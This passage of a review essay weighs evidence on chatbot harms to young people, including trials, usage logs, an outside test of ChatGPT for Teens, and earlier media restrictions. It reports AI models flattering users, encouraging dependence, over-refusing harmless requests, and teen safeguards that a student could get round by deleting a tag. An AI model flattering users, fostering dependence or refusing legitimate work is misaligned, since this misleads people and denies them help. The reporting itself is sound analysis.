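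Despite the mood boost, the estimated difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was zero after four weeks, and the data largely rule out a difference larger than 0.05 standard deviations. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, didn't clearly differ either. People who had discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. These results compare one kind of chatbot with another. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who used the model only once, but they didn't randomly assign people to the single-use or month-long study, so the trial is weaker evidence on whether a month with any chatbot is better than a month without.

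Warmth did increase attachment. On a 100-point scale, users of warm models felt 6 points sadder at the end of each week's conversations and 10 points better understood. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants accepted an offer to say goodbye to the model. Some of that was politeness, but people who had used the model for a month were considerably more likely to accept than people who had used it once.

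The researchers were most worried about the 23% of participants who grew sadder at parting while liking the model less. They called this pattern a signal of dependency, by analogy with addicts who crave a drug they no longer enjoy. About a quarter of participants would have shown it if both trends had been random noise, so the 23% figure isn't alarming by itself. The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For a warm model and emotional topics together, it was about one more in every 11. Even so, a trend in answers to a question about sadness falls far short of showing addiction, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

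This trial is relevant to the new rules for teenagers. OpenAI and several American states want to stop chatbots from claiming feelings or encouraging dependence, and the warm models made such claims while also being friendly in other ways. Their users became more attached and somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, with no gain in well-being. Adults, at least, would probably lose little from a restriction on such behaviour apart from some enjoyment.

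### Flattery

Turning up the warmth also made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

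The researchers then had 800 American adults discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a model that flattered them or one that didn't. After one conversation, the flattered group were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding flattery.

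In two further experiments, people read a reply to an imaginary dispute. Flattery had much the same effect whether its tone was friendly or machine-like, and whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. So requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, as laws such as California's SB 243 do, probably won't protect anyone from flattery, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

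Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and some who did not intend to apologise may still have done so a week later. It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to flattery and how much to the other model persuading people that they were at fault.

A longer trial dealt with the second problem by adding a neutral model that neither agreed nor disagreed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with other people. They were nearly as inclined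 to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family.

The drop in satisfaction was on a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed. People in the flattered group felt no less understood by others, were no less humble about their opinions and did not clearly think more highly of themselves. The drop is still plausible, since real friends may seem hard work after a chatbot that always agrees. But the finding that people expected human contact to take more effort came from a separate experiment, in which they had a single conversation with the AI and then predicted how a talk with a friend would go.

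In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that letting users pick a style won't solve the problem. A company would have to make its default model less flattering and accept that some users will like it less.

### Advice and therapy

Adults also tend to do what a chatbot suggests. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice, as did 60% of a comparison group who discussed only their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the two groups did not differ in well-being.

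In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that remembered their past conversations, had a profile of them, or knew nothing about them. Their views of the chatbot, including how close they felt to it, changed over the week mostly regardless of which version they had. The researchers reasonably attribute this to repeated exposure, but without a group that used no chatbot, they can't exclude other causes, such as people getting used to the questionnaires.

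The most favourable evidence comes from chatbots designed for mental health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39, and pooled 21 of them to estimate the effect on distress. Compared with control groups, chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations and depression by 0.43.

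Three things make this less impressive. The chatbots were not significantly better than other active treatments, so much of the benefit may come from getting any help at all. In 17 of the 31 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. The pooled results on distress also showed signs of publication bias, which can arise from enthusiasm for a technology as easily as from alarm about it. Feng and colleagues considered the bias negligible based on a correction called trim-and-fill. Anderson's team relied on the same method in 2010 to argue that there was little bias in the research on violent games, but Hilgard's team reached a different answer with other methods.

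Only three of the 31 trials used chatbots that compose their own replies, as ChatGPT does. Most of the other trials used chatbots that followed a script or picked from prepared answers. The review is therefore decent evidence that a scripted exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy can help a distressed student, but it doesn't show much about the effects of confiding in a general assistant.

### How the chatbot trials compare with the older experiments

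The chatbot researchers learned from the dispute over violent games. Most of the main trials had a published plan, including those by Kirk and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano, and Ibrahim and colleagues. They usually measured loneliness with standard questionnaires, which left less room to pick a convenient score afterwards. People may still give most attention to an exploratory result, but a published plan lets readers see that the result was exploratory.

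The chatbot trials also measure outcomes closer to what people fear, at least for loneliness and dependence. A rise in loneliness is a harm in itself, whereas a loud blast of noise in a violent-media experiment matters only if it predicts violence. None of the trials of general assistants and companions could test fears about suicide or psychosis.

The studies of violent media usually measured aggression minutes after a single session. Several of the chatbot trials lasted weeks, but participants spent very little time with the chatbots.

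| Trial | Participants | Time with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, average age 40 | About 2½ hours over four weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | At most 3½ hours over four weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, half of them with a chatbot | At least 3½ hours over three weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults, some without AI | 12 conversations over three weeks |
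| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people | 75 to 100 minutes over five days |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British adults | 20 minutes |

The 13-year-old in Aquilina's case report said she talked to her chatbot for five hours a night, which is more than most participants in these trials did in a month. The trials are a fair test of light use, which is how most people use chatbots, but they can't show what happens to someone who talks to one for hours every night.

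The biggest gap is in the evidence on minors. Bandura studied three-year-olds, but none of the trials in the table was designed to test children or teenagers. The closest evidence comes from the Canadian students in their first semester and the older teenagers in some of the therapy trials. *I am here for you* (2025) asked adolescents about two styles of chatbot. They trusted the "relational" style more than the "transparent" one and felt closer to it, but found it no more helpful. This suggests that warmth appeals to teenagers too, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it is good or bad for them over time.

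Researchers also made their chatbots safer than usual, as they should have. Luettgau and colleagues used a second program to catch potentially harmful advice and replace it before anyone saw it. Without this filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one such reply. Akbulut and colleagues rewrote their model's instructions after seeing it escalate users' emotions in a pilot. These precautions also removed some of the behaviour alleged in the lawsuits.

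Even without them, the trials would be too small to detect rare harm. About 800 people used the warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If such a model caused a crisis in one user in a thousand within a month, the researchers should have expected fewer than one case. Among 100 million minors, the same rate would mean 100,000 cases.

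## Usage logs and outside tests of deployed assistants

The chatbot trials were too small and too mild to detect rare harm. AI companies have much more evidence, because they store nearly every conversation with their assistants, including those of users who talk for hours every night, whereas comics publishers and broadcasters had no such record of their audiences.

Outsiders, however, can see less of what assistants produce than they could of earlier media. From 1948, a volunteer committee in Cincinnati rated comic books for parents after reading the same issues that children could buy. An assistant writes something different for every user, so outsiders have to rely on test accounts, conversations that users have published or donated, and whatever figures the company releases.

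### What OpenAI found in its logs

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed definitions of several kinds of distress, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how many users and messages fitted each. The last column applies its percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

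| Sign of distress | Share of messages | Share of users in a week | Users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts.

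These shares are so small that detection errors could exceed them. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand for psychosis or mania, it would flag about 800,000 people a week in error, more than the whole estimate of 560,000. OpenAI says that, as in screening for a rare disease, it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't say how many false alarms there are, and it warns that its estimates may change substantially.

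In American government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a weekly figure of 0.15% isn't obviously higher than we should expect.

The totals can look worse just because the audience has grown. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the same 0.15% applied to a billion users, the total would be 1.5 million people. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the number of suicidal users had risen by a quarter in a year, even though no individual user's risk had changed.

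OpenAI also used its logs to estimate that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide. But it gave no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

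In principle, a company could use its logs to distinguish a panic from reasonable concern by checking whether signs of distress were becoming more common per user or only getting more news coverage. It would have to apply the same definitions every year, but OpenAI expects its own to change so much that later figures may not be comparable.

### From 0.01% to 72%

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, while Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research institute RAND, suggest that such figures differ so much because they rest on different definitions. They applied two definitions to the same data to show how much the choice matters.

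One study used 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free access. A language model scored each conversation for mental health content. Only 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met the narrow definition, which required a real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. The broad definition included any mental health content, such as a student's request for an essay about depression, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it, 23 times as many.

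The broad figure of 4.90% may also be too high. When the researchers compared the model's labels with those of human readers on 370 conversations, they found that the model had wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that weren't about mental health. The same error rate across the whole collection would produce roughly 30,000 false alarms, about as many conversations as the broad definition found. Much of the 4.90% could therefore be false alarms, though a sample of 370 is too small to measure the error rate precisely.

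Both figures could also be too low because people who know their chats will become public are less likely to confide in the chatbot. The abstract describes a study of adolescents, but the method does not separate them from adults.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the definition. Suppose a girl sends a chatbot 1,000 messages in a year, and one of them is about feeling lonely. That is 0.1% of her messages, but in a survey that asks whether she has ever confided in a chatbot, she counts as a yes.

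| What the figure covers | Unit | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | Users in a week | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Explicit requests for psychological help | Public conversations | 0.21% | McBain and colleagues |
| Any mental health content | Public conversations | 4.90% | McBain and colleagues |
| Use for emotional support or advice | American teenagers | 12% | Pew |
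| Any use of AI companions | American teenagers | 72% | Common Sense Media |

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat transcripts donated by 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, excluding any that consisted only of role-play. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate an unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, an even higher figure than Pew's. Signs of actual harm to the user or the user's relationships appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

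The 63.2% is hardly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% for emotional attachment. Nguyen and colleagues studied people who had chosen a companion app and volunteered their chats, and they counted a whole transcript if it contained one instance of a behaviour. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours. The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% is more informative, because it suggests that most people who rely on a chatbot emotionally show no sign of harm in the transcript. A company that treated every sign of emotional reliance as an emergency would interrupt many people who seemed to be fine.

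McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, requests for clinical help and general emotional conversation separately. This would help with decisions, since a company needs the number of crises to plan its emergency safeguards, whereas a figure such as 72% is more useful for deciding whether companion chatbots deserve research. It would also help public debate, where people can misuse the large number to suggest that the most serious problem is common, or the small one to suggest that hardly anyone confides in a chatbot.

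### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the institute repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It used more than 4,000 prompts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it was safe.

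Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from the institute's own team, that other results got worse. Among replies to prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that pointed the teenager to a particular kind of doctor or therapist fell from 68% to 58%.

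Teen mode may not explain all of the decline, because OpenAI also updated its GPT-5.6 model in August. The institute, which calls this comparison a natural experiment, could have separated the two effects by running the same prompts on adult accounts before and after the launch. It is also unclear whether the new replies were worse for teenagers overall. Suggesting that a teenager talk to a parent might help more than giving a phone number, or much less if the parent is part of the problem.

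The results for parental alerts are harder to dismiss. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in serious danger. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, sometimes for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. One tester had written that she needed to "make a plan to end it". The institute received only four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

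Fowler reports that OpenAI disclosed in response that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay could explain some of the failures, but the testers also saw failures well after it had passed. Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents would reduce false alarms, which can intrude on a teenager's privacy and perhaps discourage them from confiding again. But parents would reasonably expect to hear about an explicit suicide plan the first time their child mentioned it.

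The learning features were easy to get around. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a student through a problem instead of solving it. In 43% of tests during those hours, it offered a "Show me the answer" button. A student could also leave Study Mode by deleting a short tag from the start of the message.

ChatGPT also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney of Common Sense said the teenage version wasn't "acting that differently" from its predecessor, and that parents wouldn't be able to tell (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

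The test is good evidence that several advertised protections didn't work as parents would expect. It is much weaker evidence for barring all teenagers, because the institute compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's promises and an earlier version of ChatGPT, but didn't examine how teenagers fare without a chatbot. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

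### OpenAI's own tests, and over-refusal

OpenAI tests its models too, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, it reports that the new model kept to its rules for teenagers better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas it tested:

- eating disorders
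- age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges
- sexual content
- emotional reliance
- gore
- self-harm

The first two improved most.

This result and the fall in hotline referrals that the institute found could both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI tested whether a reply broke its rules, while the institute checked whether the reply offered the help its clinicians wanted. A reply can follow OpenAI's rules without mentioning a hotline. The institute also began its second round of tests before Astra existed, so some of its results must come from an older model.

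OpenAI takes many of its test cases from real conversations and chooses difficult ones. Its general safety tests consist of cases that existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate progress. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the earlier failures were due to chance, and an equally good new model would fail less often on the same cases. Because the cases are chosen for difficulty, multiplying their failure rate by a billion users would not give a reliable estimate of failures in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use.

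A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most safety tests. Researchers therefore also give models harmless requests that look dangerous. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, which includes 250 such requests. One asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests.

OpenAI's more recent results suggest that a company can reduce both kinds of mistake. The company reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones, with fewer unnecessary refusals and judgemental caveats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this a "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a gain with no loss elsewhere.

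The six tests for teenagers have no such counterpart in the system card. They measure whether the model keeps to its limits, so a model that refused to discuss eating disorders with a 15-year-old could score well, even if she was asking how to help a friend. The institute's hotline figures are similarly one-sided. They cover only prompts that called for a crisis resource, so a chatbot that added a hotline number to every answer would score 100%. Until somebody measures unnecessary refusals to teenagers, we can't tell whether stricter rules for them have made the assistant safer or just less useful.

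### Two kinds of mistake about age

Good rules for teenagers don't help a teenager whom the system takes for an adult. OpenAI's age prediction reportedly made that mistake with about 12% of minors. To see what this could mean, suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and its software has to estimate everyone's age:

100 million × 12% = 12 million minors in the adult version

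The other 88 million would get the teenage version, along with any adults whom the system took for minors. There is no good public figure for that second mistake, so let us assume 5%:

900 million × 5% = 45 million adults in the teenage version

The teenage version would then have 133 million users, about a third of them adults. The 5% error affects almost four times as many people as the 12% error because ChatGPT has nine times as many adult users as minors.

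OpenAI can move the cut-off to reduce one kind of mistake, but doing so increases the other. Suppose a more cautious setting halved the number of missed minors to 6 million and doubled the number of misclassified adults to 90 million. Nearly half the users of the teenage version would be adults, and OpenAI would misclassify 7.5 more adults for every extra minor it protected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the teenage version protects a minor and how much it inconveniences an adult, who can leave it by proving their age. The real numbers should be lower on both sides, since minors who give their true age get the teenage version without any estimate, and better software would reduce both mistakes.

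Misclassifying adults as minors also causes over-refusal that tests of the model can miss. The model may answer an adult's question about drugs well in a test, but an actual adult may still get the restricted answer because the system has classified him as a 16-year-old.

The institute's testers looked for the opposite mistake. According to Fowler, they used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts over a week that mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version. When the testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, ChatGPT discussed what people are like at that age, but the accounts still didn't switch.

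The system may still catch some teenagers who claim to be adults, because it also considers how old an account is and when its owner is active, and testers can't easily imitate a real teenager's habits in a week. The 12% and the institute's result could therefore both be accurate. But a system that ignores a user's repeated statements of her age misses the simplest clue it could get. Some adults will type "I'm 13" as a joke or in a story, so OpenAI might not want to switch an account after one such message, but it could at least ask the user to confirm her age.

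### After the conversation ends

Logs and tests record what a chatbot said, but seldom what happened to the person afterwards. If a man tells ChatGPT that he is planning to kill himself, it urges him to call a helpline, and he never writes again, the log looks the same whether he called and recovered, moved to another assistant, or died. Nguyen and colleagues could find harm only when somebody mentioned it in the chat, so their 10.5% leaves out anyone who came to harm and didn't tell the chatbot.

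OpenAI can therefore say that fewer replies broke its guidelines, but not that fewer users came to harm. To find that out, it would have to follow up with users or match their accounts to health records, which raises serious privacy problems. Outside testers know even less about harm to users, because the 13-year-old who got no help from ChatGPT was an adult playing a part. A real girl might have had the same conversation and come to no harm, or might have hurt herself after a reply that every clinician approved of.

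## What earlier and current restrictions achieved

Because a restriction starts on a known date, researchers can compare people's lives before and after it. They can also compare the people it covers with those it doesn't. These comparisons can provide some of the evidence that logs and tests lack.

### A test for restrictions

This section calls a restriction justified if the harm was real and the restriction reduced it without drawbacks out of proportion to the benefit. A restriction was ineffective if it hardly changed what people did, and excessive if its drawbacks far outweighed its benefits. In many cases nobody measured the result, so the verdict is "unknown". These verdicts are only about results, since people who had to decide before the evidence came in may have acted sensibly and still been wrong.

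It makes sense to demand stronger evidence for rules that burden people more. The senators who investigated comics were ready to act on a mere possibility of harm. In 2011 the US Supreme Court went to the other extreme and required proof that violent games directly cause harm before a state could restrict their sale, a standard few rules could meet.

### Comics

Within about a year, the Comics Code had largely cleared newsstands of the horror and crime titles that critics hated, but much of the rest of the industry disappeared too. The historian David Hajdu reports in *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008) that the number of titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956, and he lists more than 800 artists, writers and others who never worked in comics again. About a dozen publishers closed or gave up comics. The code was only partly to blame, since television was also taking readers away.

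Delinquency didn't fall after the comics code was adopted. The federal Children's Bureau estimated that juvenile courts handled roughly 400,000 delinquency cases in 1954 and more than 500,000 in 1956. There were more teenagers each year, and the police may have become stricter, so the code could have slowed the rise without anyone noticing. But nearly all children read comics, so if crime comics had been a major cause of delinquency, as Wertham claimed, removing them should have had a visible effect on the figures.

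The code also gave its reviewers power over stories that had nothing to do with crime. In 1955 the publisher William Gaines wanted to reprint a science-fiction story against racial prejudice. In the last panel an astronaut takes off his helmet, revealing that he is Black. The reviewers objected to his race, although no rule in the code forbade Black characters. Gaines threatened to go to the press and printed the story unchanged, but he soon stopped publishing comic books and concentrated on *Mad*, a magazine that the code didn't cover.

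### Television

The Family Viewing Hour of 1975 mostly shifted television violence to later in the evening. George Gerbner's team at the University of Pennsylvania, which counted violence on television every year, found less of it in the protected hours that autumn but more afterward. CBS moved its popular comedy *All in the Family*, which dealt with racism and sex, from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m.

In 1976 a judge ruled that broadcasters were free to adopt the protected hours, but that the FCC's chairman had violated the First Amendment by pressing them to. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The FCC cleared itself of coercion in 1983, after the broadcasters had dropped the policy.

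The V-chip let parents decide what to block, but few of them used it. In a 2007 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, 16% of parents said they had ever used one, and many others didn't know their set had one. Most of the parents who had used it found it very useful. However, the chip relied on programme labels that were often missing. When Dale Kunkel and colleagues checked programmes in 1998, about four in five of those with violence lacked the violence label, so a chip set to block that label would have let them through.

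### Video games

Game ratings were also poorly enforced at first. In 2000 the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy games rated Mature, and 85% of them succeeded. The share fell to 42% in 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in the survey published in 2013. In that last survey, teenagers succeeded more often when they tried to buy a ticket to an R-rated film (24%) or a music CD with a warning label (47%).

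This didn't keep the games away from teenagers. In a survey of about 1,250 American 12- to 14-year-olds, published in 2007, roughly two-thirds of the boys named at least one Mature game among those they played most. Some had presumably got them from parents, brothers or friends. There is also no evidence that ratings reduced aggression, and the long-term studies found so little to reduce that any such benefit may have been very small. But ratings also had the more modest aim of letting parents decide what their children could buy. They achieved much of that, and adults could still buy nearly everything.

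California's law on game sales would have added fines to this system, but courts blocked it before it took effect. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck it down seven to two. Games are protected speech, so the state had to show that the law was necessary to solve an actual problem. California admitted it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors.

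Much of California's evidence came from Craig Anderson's research. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, objected that most studies found only correlations and that the effects were small. Anderson had testified in an earlier case that Bugs Bunny cartoons had effects of about the same size. The state had no plans to restrict cartoons, and its law let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the most violent game on the market. Scalia also cited the FTC's figure of 20% and thought the remaining gap was too small to justify the law.

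Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He had compiled a long list of studies on both sides, and he thought elected legislators were better placed than judges to decide which experts to believe. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but later experiments and pooled studies have weakened the case for the law, and shops were already refusing most of the sales it would have punished.

China went much further. In 2019 it limited minors to an hour and a half of online games on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 rule in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, using records of more than seven billion hours of play in China from tens of thousands of games. They classed an account's play as heavy if the account was used for at least four hours a day, six days a week.

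After China limited minors' playing time in 2019, an account was about 14% more likely to be used heavily in a given week than before. The records didn't show players' ages, so a rise among adults could have hidden a fall among minors. They also left out many of the biggest games. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time on its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later, just after the stricter 2021 limit began. Some of those minors may have switched to a parent's account. The 2019 limit therefore looks ineffective, at least outside the largest companies, and the effect of the 2021 limit is harder to judge.

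### Reporting on suicide

The best-supported restriction on media is a set of Austrian guidelines for reporting suicide. After Vienna opened its subway in 1978, people began to kill themselves there, and the number rose sharply in the mid-1980s, when newspapers covered the deaths in dramatic detail. In its 1987 guidelines, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention asked journalists to avoid sensational headlines, details of the method and romantic explanations, and to tell readers where to find help. The papers began to print short reports or none at all.

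Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by about 80% between the first and second halves of that year. The numbers were small, and a fall is likely after any unusual peak, but suicides and attempts stayed low for years afterwards, even as more people used the subway. In 2007 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck studied all of Austria and estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines than expected from the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 13 to 149. The fall was larger in regions where cooperating newspapers had more readers, which a general improvement in mental health wouldn't explain.

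In 2020 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of suicide rates after media reports on suicide. In the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% on average. When the reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. Reports on suicide in general had no clear effect. These findings support the guidelines' emphasis on how journalists report suicide, but they only show that reporting can do harm. The evidence that guidelines reduce that harm still comes mainly from Austria.

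Studies of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a teenage girl's suicide, show how hard it can be to measure the effect of a single programme. Netflix released the series on 31 March 2017. In 2019, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that there were 195 more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 over the rest of 2017. The clear rise was among boys, which was surprising because they had less reason to identify with the main character. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data and found that boys' suicides had already risen in March, before the series came out. After allowing for the upward trend in suicides over those years, he found no clear effect on boys, and the figures for girls were too uncertain to show whether the series had affected them.

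In July 2019, Netflix cut the scene that showed the suicide. Nobody knows whether this saved a life. Viewers lost about three minutes of the drama and could still watch the rest, which is a small loss even if the chance of a benefit was low.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Companies cut off 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Supporters took this as a sign of success. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues wrote that the accounts belonged to an estimated 2.5 million children, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids*.

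Surveys of children found a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the limit until three months after it.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
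| Thought children without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had a parent who didn't know they had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Australia has roughly two million children of these ages, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer had an account. That is hard to reconcile with 4.7 million removals unless many of the accounts were spare or unused, or children quickly opened new ones. A count of removed accounts measures the companies' activity and provides little evidence of what children are doing.

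The regulator had earlier reported a more favourable result, a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). Survey methods can differ, and a survey that relied on parents would tend to exaggerate the fall, since more parents had lost track of what their children were doing.

Most children who kept their accounts didn't have to trick the platform. Half said it had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrong. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being hadn't changed. Nearly two-thirds of the children said the law had made no difference to them, while 20% reported a bad effect and 12% a good one. Before the law took effect, 44% had expected it to affect them badly.

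Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over. They found no jump in social media use at the 16th birthday, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

But the researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which hints at an effect. Barnes and colleagues plan another survey a year after the limit began.

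*Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a press release from the Family Online Safety Institute, describes a third, more encouraging survey. Most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some of their accounts. People who expect a rule to help may notice real improvements that standard questionnaires don't detect, or may imagine improvements. I give more weight to eSafety's result because eSafety asked the same children the same questions before and after the ban.

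It is unclear whether the law was aimed at a real harm. In the weeks before it took effect, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 adolescents for *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age of first use explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, and unhappiness may have led some children to start earlier. Three-quarters of the social media users intended to keep using it after the law took effect, about half of them without an account.

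So the limit did little in its first three months, mainly because companies didn't enforce it. That isn't a fair test of an enforced limit. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The change in what children believe about their friends may also matter. If teenagers use social media partly because they think everybody else does, a rule could become more effective as fewer of them think so.

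### Meta's settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states about $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and misled the public about it. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), up to $17.1 billion would go to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. The main agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

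The settlement is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts at $201 billion. Florida, which didn't join the settlement, called the sum "peanuts". Thousands of suits by families and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

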